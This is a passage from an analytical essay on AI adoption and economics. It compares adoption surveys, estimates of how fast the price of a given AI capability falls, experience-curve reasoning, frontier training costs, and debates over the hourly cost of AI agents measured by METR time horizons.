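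A new model may answer medical questions better than last year's, but a company still has to build a product from it and find out how it fails on real patients. A hospital then has to decide who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in such safety-critical work, where errors have serious consequences and regulators get involved. One of their examples is a tool from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who had already spotted the problem.

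They also object to the common claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Trying a chatbot is free, whereas a computer was a large purchase, and many surveys count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user.

One reply is that because people reach AI through phones and computers they already own, the investment that slowed Mansfield's firms is mostly absent, and many workers don't wait for their employer to adopt it. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the 2025 response to the essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued that doctors were already consulting general chatbots about their cases, so caution by hospitals and regulators had not kept AI out of a safety-critical profession.

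A further reply is that AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer, can write software that links two databases or operate an old program through its ordinary screens. If agents become good enough at this, a firm could use them without first rebuilding its systems, and the long delay that David described would shrink.

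The replies are strongest for software development, where the work is already digital and a programmer can often test the result at once. Uber's engineers took to coding agents so quickly that the company used up its AI budget early, as described above. Hospitals are a harder case, because an agent may be able to connect the record systems but can't accept legal liability or make a regulator decide sooner. Doctors' informal use shows that AI can enter hospitals without permission, but asking a chatbot for a second opinion is closer to group drive than to a redesigned factory.

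The disagreement is therefore about how much of the delay is work that a capable AI could do, and how much is time spent waiting for people to agree, learn or take responsibility. Better models shorten the work, but they shorten the waiting only to the extent that people trust them. Evidence from earlier technologies can't settle the question, because none of those technologies could help with its own installation.

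### What adoption surveys count

Published figures for AI use range from a few percent to more than half, largely because they measure different things. A regular survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. That figure includes anyone who used it at all, for work or otherwise. The same survey found that people used generative AI for under 6% of all working hours.

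Official surveys of firms give lower numbers, which depend heavily on how the question is worded. In mid-2025, about 9% of companies told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. Late that year the bureau began asking about use in any business function, including tasks such as marketing and accounting, and the figure was about 17%. The new wording explains much of the apparent jump. Neither version measures how many employees use AI or how often, so a bank with thousands of daily users and a shop that once used AI to draft an advertisement can each count as one firm.

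Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reports that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used at least one of the AI technologies it tracks in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. These technologies include software that analyses text or recognises speech. The 2025 share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although firms in both countries can buy largely the same products through the EU's single market. About a third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI tools that year.

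A Microsoft report from January 2026 estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The estimate is based on activity on Microsoft customers' devices, adjusted for differences in market share and internet access, so in places where the company has few customers it is rougher than a survey. About 25% of working-age people used generative AI in richer countries and 14% in the rest, by the report's estimate, and the gap had widened since the first half of the year. Chatbots reached most of these countries within months of one another, so the countries already differ much more in how many people use the technology than in when it arrived.

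## Is the fall in AI prices an experience curve?

How far AI spreads depends partly on how long its price keeps falling, which depends on why it has been falling. If the fall is an experience curve, a slump in demand would slow it, but if it comes from research, it could continue as long as someone funded the research.

### The price of a fixed capability

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation. It took each new record score on a test as a threshold, then went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly rate of fall.

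One threshold was GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, averaged over input and output. GPT-4 Turbo passed its score for $15 that November, Claude 3 Haiku matched it for 50 cents in March 2024, and Microsoft's Phi 4 passed it for 12 cents in December 2024. The line fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year. The fall calculated from only the first and last prices is smaller, about 27-fold a year, because the line starts above the first price and ends below the last.

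Across the tests and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate comes from four models released within seven months. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives roughly 900-fold.

The 5- to 10-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found is much smaller. They calculated what it cost to run a whole test, multiplying the tokens each model used by the prices of the day, and then fitted

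ln(cost) = β0 + β1 × ln(s / (1 - s)) + β2 × t

Here s is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and t is the date in years. The middle term accounts for better models costing more. In that term, a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%, because gains get harder near the top. The coefficient β2 measures how cost changes over time at a given score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(-β2) each year. The regression includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

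The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it used only 13 data points, and the interval ran from a rise in cost of nearly half to a 32-fold fall. These estimates exclude models that others had beaten. Including those models lowers the three figures to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

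Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the cost of the whole test. This matters because reasoning models work through a problem at length, so they can cost more per question even when their price per token is lower. Their data start in April 2024, after the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per test as Epoch AI.

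The second reason is doubtful because Epoch AI found the reverse. Its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it dropped data from before January 2024. The first reason fits better. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because price per token is misleading for them, and among the remaining models, the cost of a whole test fell nearly as fast as the price per token. Reasoning models became common during the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

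### Slower estimates from 2026

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 62 launch prices and price changes into three tiers by price per million input tokens. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier (under 50 cents), every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the top tier (above $5). These are yearly falls of 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.2-fold. Time explains only 19% of the variation in the cheapest tier, 31% in the middle and 3% at the top.

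Grouping models into tiers also hides much of the fall in prices. When a company sells GPT-4's level of performance for $2 instead of $30, that performance has moved from the top tier to the middle one, and the 15-fold drop doesn't appear in either tier's trend. Du's figures are closer to a history of what companies charge for each class of product.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the method that statistical offices apply to computer prices. He estimated one capability score for each model from 64 tests, then regressed list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 on capability and date. For a given capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. This is an average across the whole market, including models that nobody would choose on price.

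Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano were added to the price lists. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026. He could not tell whether the price of a completed task had fallen, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use.

His estimate depends heavily on which tests he includes. Six of the nine he could check behaved differently for newer models, as they would if developers had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but across his methods it cut the estimated fall from 40–59% a year to 29–32%. Epoch AI had warned of the same problem, which makes a small model trained on the test questions look like a cheap source of a capability it only partly has.

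*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. Almost all of the fall came from new models, since companies rarely cut the price of an existing one. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave a new estimate of a 13-fold fall a year. According to Zhu, it tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

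| Estimate | What the price is for | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token from the cheapest model at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | the cheapest route to a given performance | since 2023 | 13× |
| Zhang and colleagues | a token, adjusted for quality | 2024 to 2026 | about 3× |
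| Zhu | a token at a given capability, market average | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Du | a token within a price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2× to 1.9× |

Most of the variation in these estimates comes from which buyer they describe. The higher figures describe a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, and the lower ones describe the market as a whole. None describes the newest models, whose running costs have been rising. The switching customer matters more for diffusion, because a newcomer to AI has no old supplier to leave. An estimate that prices for that customer have fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023 seems reasonable, though Zhu's result for 2026 is a reason to doubt that this rate still holds.

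### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Part of the fall comes from competition rather than technology. A company with no rivals can charge far more than its costs, and rivals then force the price down. This is a one-time fall that ends when price reaches cost, while technical progress can keep lowering the cost itself.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of better algorithms using open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. They then removed the effect of hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, or 1.4-fold. They attribute the remaining declines, 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

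Competition accounts for the gap between the price fall for all models and the smaller fall for open-weight ones. On the mathematics problems, prices fell 11.7-fold for all models, which is 2.5 times the fall for open-weight ones. The full fall therefore splits into factors of 1.4 for hardware, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. On GPQA Diamond, the factor for competition is only about 1.15.

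The algorithmic part is what remains after dividing out the other two, so it includes anything those two don't capture. It combines different kinds of work, such as better training data, distillation (training a small model on a stronger model's outputs) and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Among all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, including those that an earlier model had beaten, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than hardware alone should have delivered, leaving nothing to attribute to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the makers of the beaten models were aiming at speed or at skills the test doesn't measure.

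In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated a rate of between 3-fold and 12-fold a year for open-weight models, depending on the method. Du's split attributes the whole fall to software and design, and none of it to hardware. "About 3-fold" is therefore a central guess, with serious estimates above and below it.

Du also gives an example of price competition. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. A few months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged 55 cents for its own reasoning model, R1. Du takes this as proof that o1's price was mostly profit margin. That assumes DeepSeek covered its costs at 55 cents and that the two models cost about the same to run, and Du shows neither. Still, learning from production could not plausibly cut costs 27-fold in a few months, so most of the gap must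 have some other explanation.

### Sahal's equivalence

If we plotted price against the number of tokens ever generated, the points would probably lie on a line. This would be very weak evidence that production caused the rest of the fall, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979.

Suppose cost falls steadily over time for some reason unconnected with production, and cumulative output happens to grow steadily too:

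C = C0 e^(-μt) and Z = Z0 e^(rt)

The second equation gives t = ln(Z/Z0) / r. Putting this into the first gives

C = C0 (Z/Z0)^(-μ/r)

This is Wright's law with a = μ/r. The data will fit an experience curve perfectly, even though the derivation doesn't assume that making more of the product lowers its cost. Cost would fit equally well against any other quantity that grew at a steady rate over the same years, even an irrelevant one.

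Lafond and colleagues checked this on their 51 technologies. They estimated a directly from costs and production, then separately from the two growth rates, and the results matched closely. Nagy and colleagues had found the same in 2013 on very similar data. The match holds even where learning can't plausibly explain the result. The cost of neoprene rubber fell about 2.1% a year while cumulative production grew only 1.5%, which implies a learning rate of 63%. Part of that high rate comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimated production before their records began, but it is hard to believe that neoprene workers learned so much more per tonne than anyone else.

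They compared the two forecasting methods by hindcasting and found them about equally good. They took six years of data on a technology, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened, repeating this for every possible starting year. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. For solar panels, both methods predicted a fall of about 12% a year.

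Cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derived that if output grows at a continuous rate g, the variance of growth in cumulative output is approximately the variance of growth in yearly output multiplied by tanh(g/2). For a product growing 10% a year, the multiplier is about 0.05. Even large swings in yearly output then barely affect the growth of cumulative output, which looks like a time trend.

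AI is different in this respect. If token output grows 37-fold a year, as one set of figures suggests, the multiplier is 0.95, and about 97% of all tokens ever generated date from the past twelve months. A sharp slowdown in use would therefore slow the growth of the cumulative total almost at once. AI would be a better test of Wright's law than most of the 51 technologies, but only after such a slowdown.

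Other researchers disagree about how the two methods compare. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which experience curves beat time trends by a wide margin. They also cite work by Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved a lot when companies had hardly begun to produce them, which Wright's law can't explain.

### A learning rate for AI

Sahal's result also gives a quick way to calculate what the learning rate would be if production did cause the fall. If the price falls by a factor p each year and cumulative output grows by a factor g, then

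a = ln p / ln g

and the learning rate is 1 - 2^(-a), as before.

Figures for output are scarce. Daily token use in China rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion by March 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), which cites Chinese press reports of government data. That is a 1,400-fold rise over two years, or about 37-fold a year. When output grows this steadily, cumulative output grows at the same rate.

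With p = 5 and g = 37, a is 1.61/3.61, or 0.45, and the learning rate is 27%. Output doubles about 5.2 times a year, and 0.73^5.2 is about 0.2, which matches the fivefold fall in price. A rate of 27% is well within the usual range and close to the 23% that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar panels, but this similarity alone does not show that AI is an ordinary technology following an experience curve.

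The inputs are too uncertain to support that. "Early 2024" may mean January, in which case the period is about 2.2 years and output grew 27-fold a year. The token count also includes image and video generation, and it covers only China, while the prices are worldwide. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in early 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, or about 36-fold growth a year. This is close to the Chinese figure, but some of OpenRouter's growth may have come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

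A token is also a poor unit of output, because a token from a small model in 2024 and one from a large reasoning model in 2026 are different products, whereas Wright could count aircraft of roughly the same kind. One alternative is to count computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. The table gives the implied learning rate for each combination.

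| Yearly fall in price | Output grows 4× a year | Output grows 27× a year | Output grows 37× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (Zhu) | 23% | 10% | 9% |
| 3× (algorithms only) | 42% | 21% | 19% |
| 5× (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 55% | 29% | 27% |
| 10× (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 68% | 38% | 36% |
| 13× (Epoch AI, 2026) | 72% | 42% | 39% |
| 50× (Epoch AI, 2025, median) | 86% | 56% | 53% |

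The learning rate ranges from 9% to 86%. It depends heavily on the price series, and about as much on whether output is counted in tokens or computation. Most entries in the token columns look like ordinary learning rates, partly because output has grown so fast. Dividing by a large ln g makes even a steep fall in price look modest per doubling.

Wright's law and a time trend predict very different prices if output growth slows. Suppose the price has been falling 5-fold a year while output grew 37-fold a year, and output growth then drops to 3-fold a year. Under Wright's law, with a at 0.45, the price would then fall only 1.6-fold a year. Under a time trend, it would keep falling 5-fold a year. After three years, the price would be about 4 times lower under Wright's law and 125 times lower under the time trend.

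### Demand and research as rival causes

Low prices raise output, so some of the apparent learning may be reverse causation. Lafond and colleagues set this problem aside to keep their model simple, but it is probably serious for AI. Suppose production has no effect on cost and researchers cut the price 5-fold a year. Suppose also that customers use 5 times as many tokens when the price falls 5-fold, and that growing awareness and new uses would raise demand 7.4-fold a year even at a constant price. Output then grows 5 × 7.4, or 37-fold, a year. The implied learning rate is again 27%, even though the true rate is zero.

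Over shorter periods, demand can push prices up. TrendForce reported that as token use surged in China in spring 2026, Alibaba Cloud raised the price of some computing services by 5% to 34% and Tencent Cloud raised its own by 5%. It attributed the increases partly to more expensive memory chips and other components. An experience curve describes a trend over years, so a few months of rising prices don't refute it, but they show that output and price can rise together when suppliers run short of capacity.

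Research is the most obvious rival cause, because AI companies have expanded it so quickly. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. Pooling four estimates, he finds that algorithmic efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. By his figures, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A plot of cost against research effort would therefore show a smooth curve with a learning rate of about 52%, even though it left out tokens.

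This shows that research could account for the whole algorithmic part of the fall, but not that it does. Tadepalli's curve has the same weakness as one drawn with tokens, since staff numbers also grew at a steady rate. The efficiency figure is also uncertain. Estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the one he relies on most comes from the open-weight prices that Gundlach and colleagues collected. Spending on compute has also grown exponentially, and the published totals don't separate the computers that do research from those that serve customers. Tokens, staff and compute all rose together over about three years, so no regression could separate their effects.

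Other evidence does favour research over operating experience as the explanation for falling prices. Zhang and colleagues found that the list prices of closed models changed in fewer than 5% of the months the models were on sale. If companies learned to run a model more cheaply by serving it, customers rarely benefited until a new model came out. This evidence isn't decisive, because companies may have kept the savings as profit, and because new models draw on what engineers learned from running the old ones, just as each generation of transistors drew on experience with the last.

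It is more telling that the cheapest suppliers have not always been the most experienced. In Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Phi 4 and DeepSeek-V3 both set record-low prices for a given score within weeks of their release, before customers had used them much. Neither company had nearly as much experience as OpenAI in serving language models under its own name. A newcomer that undercuts the most experienced producer must have got its advantage from better design and training, or from knowledge that leaked out of other companies. Companies surely learn something from production, because one with many customers can process their requests together and keep its chips busy. But that is partly an advantage of size, which a large new entrant could have from the start.

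Production also affects cost by funding research. Revenue from tokens pays for research, and the prospect of selling more tokens persuades investors to fund more of it. Lafond and colleagues mention a version of this argument for other industries, in which experience raises expected sales, which make research worth paying for. On this account a slump in demand would slow the fall in price after all, but with a delay, and by less than Wright's law predicts if governments or patient investors kept funding the laboratories.

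### Technologies that never enter the data

All of these comparisons rely on records of technologies that got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues took theirs from published experience curves, and many of the series cover chemicals that the Boston Consulting Group chose for its own study. They started with 53 technologies that had improved significantly, then dropped the electric range because its production had not grown and DNA sequencing because they had no production figures for it. They acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased, and think similar bias almost certainly produced the classic 20% learning rate.

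Like the diffusion studies, this sample can't show how often new technologies succeed. Supersonic airliners would be hard to include because manufacturers built so few that a curve would have hardly any points. The sample also omits technologies whose costs rose with experience, such as nuclear power in some countries. A forecaster who applies the sample's average learning rate to AI assumes that AI will be one of the successes.

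The AI price series are filtered in a similar way. Epoch AI kept a model only if it was cheaper than every earlier one at the same threshold, so its prices can only go down. It also fitted a line only where there were at least four such prices, which excludes any capability whose price fell once or twice and then stuck. Gundlach and colleagues removed cases where the price of an old model rose, usually because the cheapest supplier had stopped offering it. This was sensible for measuring technical progress, but a customer who depended on that model had to pay more or switch.

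AI's record is also short, with only about three yearly changes. In the simplest form of the model that Lafond and colleagues use, with steady growth, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes in the data. With three changes, the typical error ten years ahead is more than six times an ordinary year's fluctuation. That calculation assumes the future will be like the past, but AI output and investment have risen every year so far, so there is no data on what happens to AI prices when they fall.

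## What the best models cost to train and run

Buyers who always want the newest model face a different cost trend from those content with last year's. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. If those rates held for all 19 months of their data, the record-holder ended the period costing about 6 times as much to run on the slowest-rising test and nearly 100 times as much on the fastest-rising one.

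The best models can become more expensive to run even as token prices fall, because the newest record-setting models use more tokens per task. They also tend to be larger, so each token takes more computation than a small model's.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much progress came with higher spending by regressing test scores on date, then adding the cost of running the test and measuring how much the yearly gain shrank. On the PhD-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, it shrank by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on a log-odds scale. It shrank less on competition mathematics, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on fixing software bugs, from 1.1 to 0.89. They suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to test matched the score of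 a model that had cost $1 to test about three months earlier.

These results cover models at every price. The record-holders alone provide only seven data points on the science questions and five on each of the other tests, so the range of 3-fold to 18-fold is rough.

The starting cost also matters. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, but the test has 500 bugs, so a $2,000 run costs $4 per bug. In contrast, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues worry that if frontier costs keep rising, only a smaller group of rich users will be able to afford the best models, which many ordinary consumers can use today.

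### Training runs and company budgets

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and has risen roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, mostly because chips have improved. At that rate, a frontier training run costs about 150 times as much as it did four years earlier.

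Companies' total spending on compute has grown about as fast as the cost of individual models, but it is a poorer measure of what any one model costs because it includes the machines that serve customers. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

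Customers have so far paid for much of this spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the two companies' combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's share was reportedly $65 billion, while its compute spending ran at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the next thing to stop frontier compute from growing.

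The margin depends on revenue continuing to grow at a rate that almost no large company has managed before. Suppose a developer's largest training run costs 10% of its yearly revenue. If revenue doubles each year while the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold, the run would cost as much as the developer's entire yearly revenue after about four years.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also closer to the limit of what they can fund from their operations. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest of them would spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the spending of five such companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside money.

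Chip supply also limits the growth of training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while that of frontier training runs grows about fivefold. The largest run's share of new computing power therefore doubles every year. If that share were 1% now, it would reach 100% in under seven years. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. It also thinks that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes, since AI capital expenditure is already near $1 trillion a year.

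Training the best models is therefore already too expensive for nearly everyone, and its cost can't keep growing indefinitely. Whether the newest models are also too expensive to use is a separate question, and the most developed debate about it compares the cost of using them with the cost of paying the people whose work they might do.

### Ord's hourly cost

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons by giving them software tasks and recording how long skilled people take on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

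p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half.

METR's headline figures show the best a model can do, regardless of cost. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that these figures don't show whether anyone would want to pay for that performance. By his figures, the number of parameters in models grew 4,000-fold over seven years, and the number of tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold. If the cost of an agent's work grows faster than the length of the tasks it can do, the agent becomes less competitive with human labour even though it can do longer tasks.

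Ord used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money it may spend per task. Dividing METR's total spending by the time horizon could have given a figure many times too high, because METR runs models until more computation stops helping, and often far past that point.

If B is that budget and H(B) is the time horizon the agent reaches with it, Ord's hourly cost is B / H(B), in dollars per hour of human work. This cost is lowest at what he calls the sweet spot, where 1% more money buys 1% more time horizon. Beyond it, 1% more money buys less than that. At his saturation point, the agent needs 10% more money for 1% more time horizon. He admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to what METR's headline figures measure.

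At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. A human engineer cost $120 an hour. The agents' hourly costs rose quickly on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the point where more spending barely extended the length of task it could complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or a budget of $525 per task.

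Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and inferred that practical use would fall increasingly behind METR's trend. He noted that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive predecessor. He suspected that the newer models' true costs were several times lower.

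### A reply from individual tasks

A 2026 reply on LessWrong used METR's records of individual attempts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimated each attempt's cost from the number of tokens and the model's price, then divided that by the cost of a person doing the same task. For successful attempts on tasks whose length was within about a quarter of the model's time horizon, the median cost was roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one frontier model to the next.

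Much of the disagreement comes from Ord's numerator, B, which is the most an agent may spend on any one task and can be far above what it usually spends. The time horizon is also a single number fitted to all the tasks, so successes on very long tasks raise it.

Suppose an agent solves most one-hour tasks for about $1 each and a few six-hour tasks for about $20 each. With a budget of $1 per task, it has a time horizon of one hour. Raising the budget to $20 adds the six-hour successes and increases the fitted time horizon to, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $20 by 1.6 to get $12.50 an hour. But the agent spent $1 an hour on the short tasks and $3.33 an hour on the long ones, both far below $12.50.

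GPT-5 shows the same pattern in METR's data. Its successful attempts on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to give a time horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the further rise came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. According to the reply, Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much between models can create or hide a trend.

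Ord's number still answers a real question, which is how large a budget someone must allow to get the headline time horizon. A company that quotes METR's figure for o3 while allowing $5 a task will be disappointed. The reply's most useful calculation deals with this directly, by asking how long a task a model can complete under a strict spending limit:

P(succeeds within the limit) = P(succeeds) × P(within the limit, given success)

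Both terms vary with the length of the task, and the affordable time horizon is the longest task for which their product is at least one half. The reply uses cost limits from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost. At the wage Ord used, the strictest limit is $3.75 per hour of human work. Among models released since the start of 2024, the time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, with or without a cost limit.

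A doubling time of 3.0 months gives 16-fold growth in a year, and one of 3.3 months gives 12-fold. Even if the strictest limit produced the slowest growth, the affordable time horizon would fall behind the unlimited one by only about a fifth to a quarter each year. That is much less than Ord expected from his argument, and it is the strongest evidence against a widening gap.

### Selection in the reply

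The reply's 3% figure is less reliable than its trend, because it leaves out failed attempts. Models tend to succeed on the tasks that are easy for them, which are also the cheap ones. The long tasks they finish are therefore unlikely to be typical of tasks of that length, which probably explains why, among successes, the cost relative to a person's fell as tasks got longer.

If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success is 6% of human pay. If each failure costs five times as much, because the agent keeps trying until it runs out of budget, the figure is 18%. In the reply, including failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. At the task length where models succeed 80% of the time, costs stayed well below human pay, though o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there.

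The spending limits raise a similar problem, because the reply applied them afterwards, to attempts in which the agents had no reason to economise. An agent that knew about the limit might have found a cheaper way to finish or given up early. The reply's prices are also rough, because METR's records give total tokens without separating what the model read from what it wrote. The reply assumed an even split, which it found reasonable on the few tasks with an exact cost.

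None of these problems obviously affects newer models more than older ones, so the flat trend is more credible than the 3% figure. Even at several times the cost, the agents would be far cheaper than an engineer.

### Costs that neither calculation includes

Only half of the attempts succeed, so someone has to check which ones did. METR can check its tasks automatically, but an employer often can't. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking a two-hour job, the checking costs about 8% as much as having a human do the job, which is more than the model costs to run. An unnoticed failure may cost more than the job was worth.

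Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The cost of an hour's worth of benchmark tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of an hour's worth of useful work.

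Both calculations also depend on METR's estimates of how long people take. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of the same size in the human cost would change the reply's 3% to between about 1% and 7%.

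Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cost per human hour may look low for a model with a time horizon of about 30 minutes and rise at longer horizons, even if developers build and price models the same way.

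The evidence is also thinnest for the long tasks that now matter. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At Ord's wage, 27 hours of an engineer's time costs $3,240. If a model's successful attempt still costs 3% as much as a person's work at that length, which nobody has shown, it would cost about $100. The cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability can therefore rise quickly even when the cost relative to a person stays the same.

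### When the agent has to run experiments

In research and engineering, tokens can be a small part of the cost of running an agent, because an agent that tests its ideas also uses other machines. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that counts both costs, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

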